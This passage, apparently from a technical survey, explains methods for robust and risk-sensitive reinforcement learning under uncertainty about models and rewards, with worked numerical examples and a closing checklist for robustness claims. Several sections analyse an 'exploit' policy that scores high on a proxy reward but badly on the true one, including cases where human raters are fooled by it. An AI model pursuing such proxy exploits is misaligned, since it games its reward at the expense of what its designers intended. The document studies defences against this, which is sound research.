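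In their experiments, μ consists of altered versions of the training environment. Each version multiplies every observed movement by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A quantity that never changes in training therefore stays constant in every version.

Queeney and Benosman trained policies on five simulated control tasks, each with a limit on how often the agent could break a safety rule, and tested them under altered physics. They report how many of the policies stayed within the limit, over all tasks and test conditions:

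| Training method | Policies within the safety limit |
|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% |
| Plain average over μ | 74% |
| Risk-averse measure over μ | 80% |
| Random physics, varying the parameter that the test changes | 76% |
| Random physics, varying a different parameter | 55% |
| Adversary that interferes during training | 82% |

Of the 29 points gained over standard training, 23 came from considering more than one model, and only 6 from being risk-averse about them. The two versions with random physics show how much the results depend on which models the designers include. The theorem doesn't rule out the 20% of failures, because nothing ensures that the test conditions correspond to reweightings of μ. Queeney and Benosman write that robustness depends on the user's choice of μ and ρ.

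Their method is risk-neutral about chance, but Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use one risk measure for chance and another for uncertainty about the model. They motivate this with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. She could pool all the candidate distributions into one and take its CVaR at level 0.05, or she could take that CVaR within each candidate and average the results over the worst half of the candidates.

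For the agent with two candidate crash probabilities, the pooled CVaR at level 0.10 is 10, as before. The CVaR is 5 under one model and 55 under the other. Averaging these values over the worst half of the models, by probability, gives 15. Averaging over the worst tenth gives 55, which is enough to make the agent take the detour.

Han and colleagues update the distribution over models with Bayes' theorem as data arrive, and prove that it converges to the true model of the training environment. The outer risk measure then has no effect, because no uncertainty about the model remains. This is appropriate if the agent will operate in the training environment, but if it will operate in a different one, the outer risk measure no longer protects it against the differences between the two.

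### Doubt that persists and doubt that renews itself

A distribution over models does not specify whether the model is drawn once or redrawn at every step. Suppose a machine's probability of working on any given day is either 99% or 50%, with both equally likely. If the probability is drawn once and stays fixed, the machine has about a 45% chance of working ten days in a row. If the probability is redrawn every day, the chance is about 5%.

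Most ignorance is of the first kind, since a road or a machine has properties that persist. Benyamine and colleagues cover both kinds and show that applying the most pessimistic risk measure to the random model recovers the robust Markov decision process. They also prove that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return, and under mild further conditions, ordinary dynamic programming is compatible with only three ways of handling the unknown model: assuming the worst, assuming the best, and taking the plain average. It is therefore incompatible with CVaR over models.

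The nested formulas avoid this obstacle by applying the risk measure again at each step, which lets the adversary choose new weights every time. This makes the problem solvable but changes what the agent guards against. A user who wants CVaR over fixed models needs a different algorithm, such as one that adds information to the state or improves the policy by gradient steps.

### CVaR in the worst model of a set

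A robust decision process needs no distribution over models. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) study a version in which the agent minimises the highest CVaR over a set of transition kernels. This separates model error from bad luck in the same way as the credal rule. Their set is still a neighbourhood of a nominal kernel, and the user supplies its size, K.

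If the density ratio is at most K, the problem reduces to ordinary CVaR at level α/K. For a single decision, this is the rule for dividing the budget between model error and bad luck. The reduction fails for longer tasks because the limit K applies to each transition, while CVaR has one budget for the whole run.

The leaking pipe from earlier is a counterexample. Suppose two inspections each miss the leak with probability 90%, and the leak costs 100 if both miss it. With K = 1.05 and α = 1, the adversary can raise each probability to 94.5%, so the worst expected cost is 0.945² × 100 = 89.3. The CVaR at level 1/1.05 is 1.05 × 0.9² × 100 = 85.05, which is lower than this worst case, and the difference grows with the number of inspections.

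Ni and Lai also let K vary with the state and action. A user could then make the set narrow where there are many observations and wide where there are few. The user would still need a source for the values of K, such as the limits for clean trips.

### The written reward as evidence

The same approach works for rewards if the agent treats the proxy reward as evidence about what the designers wanted, rather than as the definition of its task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent starts with a prior over possible true rewards and considers how likely the designers would have been to write this proxy if each were the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the agent can ask the designers further questions, states the key assumption that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour, as judged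 by the true reward, in the training environment.

The detour past a school did unrecorded harm worth 200 on every trip. Suppose the designers wrote their proxy cost function for a town without schools. Driving there would have been the same whether the true cost of passing a school was 0 or 200, so the proxy is no evidence for either value. If the prior gave each value a probability of one half, the posterior does too. In the new town, the detour then has an expected cost of 120, so the agent takes the shortcut.

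The method has two weak points. The first is the list of features. Reward functions in this literature are often weighted sums of known features, and if passing a school isn't among them, no candidate reward can penalize it. The second is the assumption about the training environment. If the training town did have a school, and the designers never noticed the cars going past it, the agent would conclude that they didn't mind and become more confident in the wrong reward.

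An agent that has a distribution over rewards still needs a way to plan with it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions maximising the worst-case reward, either state by state or over a whole trajectory, and comparing each state's reward with that of a reference point.

The reference point for measuring rewards can change which action has the best worst case. Suppose that under one candidate reward, waiting is worth 0 and driving 1, while under another, waiting is worth 1,000 and driving 999. Driving has the better worst case, 1 against 0. The second candidate has no influence on this result because a large constant, which is irrelevant to the choice, raises both of its values far above those of the first. If rewards are instead measured relative to waiting, waiting is worth 0 under both candidates, while driving is worth +1 under the first and −1 under the second,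 so an agent that maximises the worst case waits.

### CVaR over a posterior of rewards

Brown and colleagues, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), balance the average over possible rewards against the CVaR. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π under reward r, the agent maximises

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[V_r(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V_r(\pi)\big],$$

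where r has the posterior distribution, λ is between 0 and 1, and CVaR averages over the worst fraction α of *rewards*.

This reverses the earlier result for the exploit. Suppose the honest policy has an expected return of 9.4 under every candidate reward. The exploit has a certain proxy return of 20, but the posterior gives a 5% chance that its true return is −50 and a 95% chance that it is 20. The exploit's expected true return is 16.5, so a risk-neutral agent chooses it. Under CVaR over outcomes, at α = 0.10, the exploit is worth 20. CVaR over rewards, at the same α, averages the 5% at −50 with another 5% at 20, which gives −15, so the agent chooses the honest policy.

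The protection depends on the probability that the posterior assigns to the bad interpretation. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the exploit would be worth 13 and the agent would choose it. The agent's choice changes at about 1.5%. If no candidate reward penalized the exploit, its value would be 20 at every α, as it was without a posterior.

In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), such a distribution can be a prior from earlier tasks, or a posterior from demonstrations, from people's preferences between demonstrations, or from a proxy reward by inverse reward design. Brown and colleagues report better overall performance than both a maxmin and a risk-neutral method for learning from demonstrations. They add that computing a posterior from demonstrations usually requires repeatedly solving a full decision problem, which makes this approach hard to apply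 to complex control tasks.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Computing an exact posterior for a large neural network is infeasible, so the usual substitute is an ensemble of several networks trained separately on the same task. An agent with an ensemble of reward models can rate each action by the lowest score the models give it, and so avoid actions on which they disagree.

How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model has an independent 50% chance of giving the exploit a low score. With five models, at least one gives it a low score about 97% of the time. Now suppose all of them learned from people who were fooled by the exploit, and each scores it at 20 plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of five scores averages 17.7, and the lowest of a hundred averages 15.0. Both are above the honest policy's 9.4 and far above the true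 value of −50, because adding models does not remove the error they share.

Chenreddy and Delage examine a common ensemble method in which networks estimate long-run returns instead of rewards, and the lowest estimate stands in for a lower confidence bound. They object that the method often needs many networks and tends to mix up uncertainty from lack of knowledge with randomness in outcomes. It also takes the minimum separately for each action. If one network estimates returns of 10 and 0 for two actions and another estimates 0 and 10, the method assigns a value of 0 to a coin flip between them, though the coin flip is worth 5 under each network's estimates.

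They replace the separate minima with a set of plausible values for all the actions together. In the example, a set that contains only mixtures of the two networks' estimates gives the coin flip a worst case of 5. But the spread still comes from training. Chenreddy and Delage warn that without extra measures, such as stopping early, a distribution collapsed to a single point can satisfy their training objective. The agent would then appear certain without having learned more about its environment.

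Löhr and colleagues tested how ensembles behave on unfamiliar inputs, though with image classifiers rather than reward models. They trained classifiers on microscope images of blood cells, then corrupted the test images increasingly severely. Accuracy fell considerably, but the credal sets of the competing methods grew only slightly. Most of these methods measure disagreement between networks trained on the same data. Credal sets based on local evidence grew much more.

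Ensembles did better at flagging entirely different images. Löhr and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in pictures of house numbers. An ensemble's uncertainty was higher for a random house number than for a random photograph 97.0% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the local method. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore carries information, but it tracked gradual deterioration poorly.

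### A reward set that allows for false answers

Ni and Lai give the most complete guarantee for a learned reward in their work on corrupted human feedback. People compare trajectories, and an adversary may reverse up to C of their answers. The agent keeps a set of plausible rewards around its current estimate. The radius of the set has separate terms for the bias of the estimation method, randomness in honest answers, and reversed answers. Ni and Lai prove that, with a stated probability, the true reward stays in the set through every episode.

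To keep the set small, the agent gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly explored features, where one false answer could do the most damage. This limits how much any answer can contribute, and the third term is C times that limit. In simulations with known transitions and 20 reversals among 6,000 comparisons, the total performance lost was about 2,600 to 2,700 with the weighting, depending on the type of attack, and about 5,400 to 5,500 without it. The true reward stayed in the set in every trial, with or without the weighting.

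The proof has four main conditions. The true reward is a weighted sum of features the agent knows, with weights in a known range. The agent knows the formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preferring one trajectory. The honest answers follow that formula. C is an upper limit on the number of reversals. The set that made no allowance for reversals excluded the true reward in two of ten trials with 60 reversals (1% of the comparisons) and in every trial with 80.

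The "true reward" here is whatever reward the honest answers are based on. If an exploit looks good to everyone who judges it, no answer counts as reversed, and the set narrows towards a reward that scores the exploit highly.

The main theorem also bounds only the total performance the agent loses over all episodes, not the performance of any one policy. To explore, the agent plans with the most favourable reward in its set. The same set can give a guarantee for one policy if the transitions are known. The policy's lowest CVaR under any reward in the set is then a lower bound on its true CVaR, with the same probability.

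### When the truth is outside the set

Every set in these methods depends on something that its data can't supply, which for Bayesian methods is the prior. An engineer who starts by considering all crash probabilities equally likely will be 95% sure, after ten trips without a crash, that the crash probability is below 23.8%. A colleague whose prior is equivalent to having already seen a thousand crash-free trips gets a limit of 0.3% from the same ten. If the true probability is 5%, the colleague's limit is wrong, but ten crash-free trips will still happen 60% of the time, so the data will often fail to reveal the error.

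More data would eventually resolve the uncertainty in this case, but they don't help if the prior or the list of hypotheses excludes the truth. Suppose the engineer rules out crash probabilities above 20%, and then half of the trips end in a crash. The posterior becomes very narrow just below 20%, so the agent looks well informed. The same happens when a reward feature is missing.

Limits that use no prior, such as the one for clean trips, instead assume something about where the data come from. A user can check some of these assumptions by looking at new trips or by showing the agent's behaviour to people who didn't write the reward, but each check covers only the conditions in which it was done.

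### Questions to ask of a certificate

Five questions bring these assumptions into the open when someone claims that a policy is robust.

1. **Which quantity is uncertain?** A set of crash probabilities gives no protection against a wrong cost for a crash.
2. **What is at the centre of the set?** It may be an estimate from data, a simulator or a guess.
3. **What determines its size?** If the size would be the same after ten trips as after ten thousand, it doesn't measure ignorance.
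4. **Why should the truth be inside?** The answer should name the assumptions and say how someone could find out that they are false.
5. **Does the bound concern the average or the tail?** After 100 clean trips, the shortcut's average cost is at most 2.95, but its CVaR at level 0.10 could be as high as 29.5.

The table applies the questions to CVaR on its own and to five of the alternatives.

| Method | Uncertain quantity | Centre | Size set by | Reason to expect the truth inside | Average or tail |
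|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR alone | outcome probabilities | nominal model | risk level | none supplied | average |
| Limit from clean trips | crash probability | observed rate of zero | number of trips | independent trips, unchanged conditions | average, or tail if the user adds CVaR |
| Löhr and colleagues | outcome probabilities | local estimate | local evidence and cut-off | large-sample theory, good descriptions of the inputs | tail |
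| Queeney and Benosman | transition model | distribution μ | risk measure | the user's choice of μ | average within each model |
| CVaR over rewards | reward | posterior | prior, data and risk level | prior and feature list include the true reward | average return, in the worst fraction of rewards |
| Ni and Lai on false answers | reward | estimate from comparisons | number of comparisons and C | known features, known answer formula, valid C | tail |
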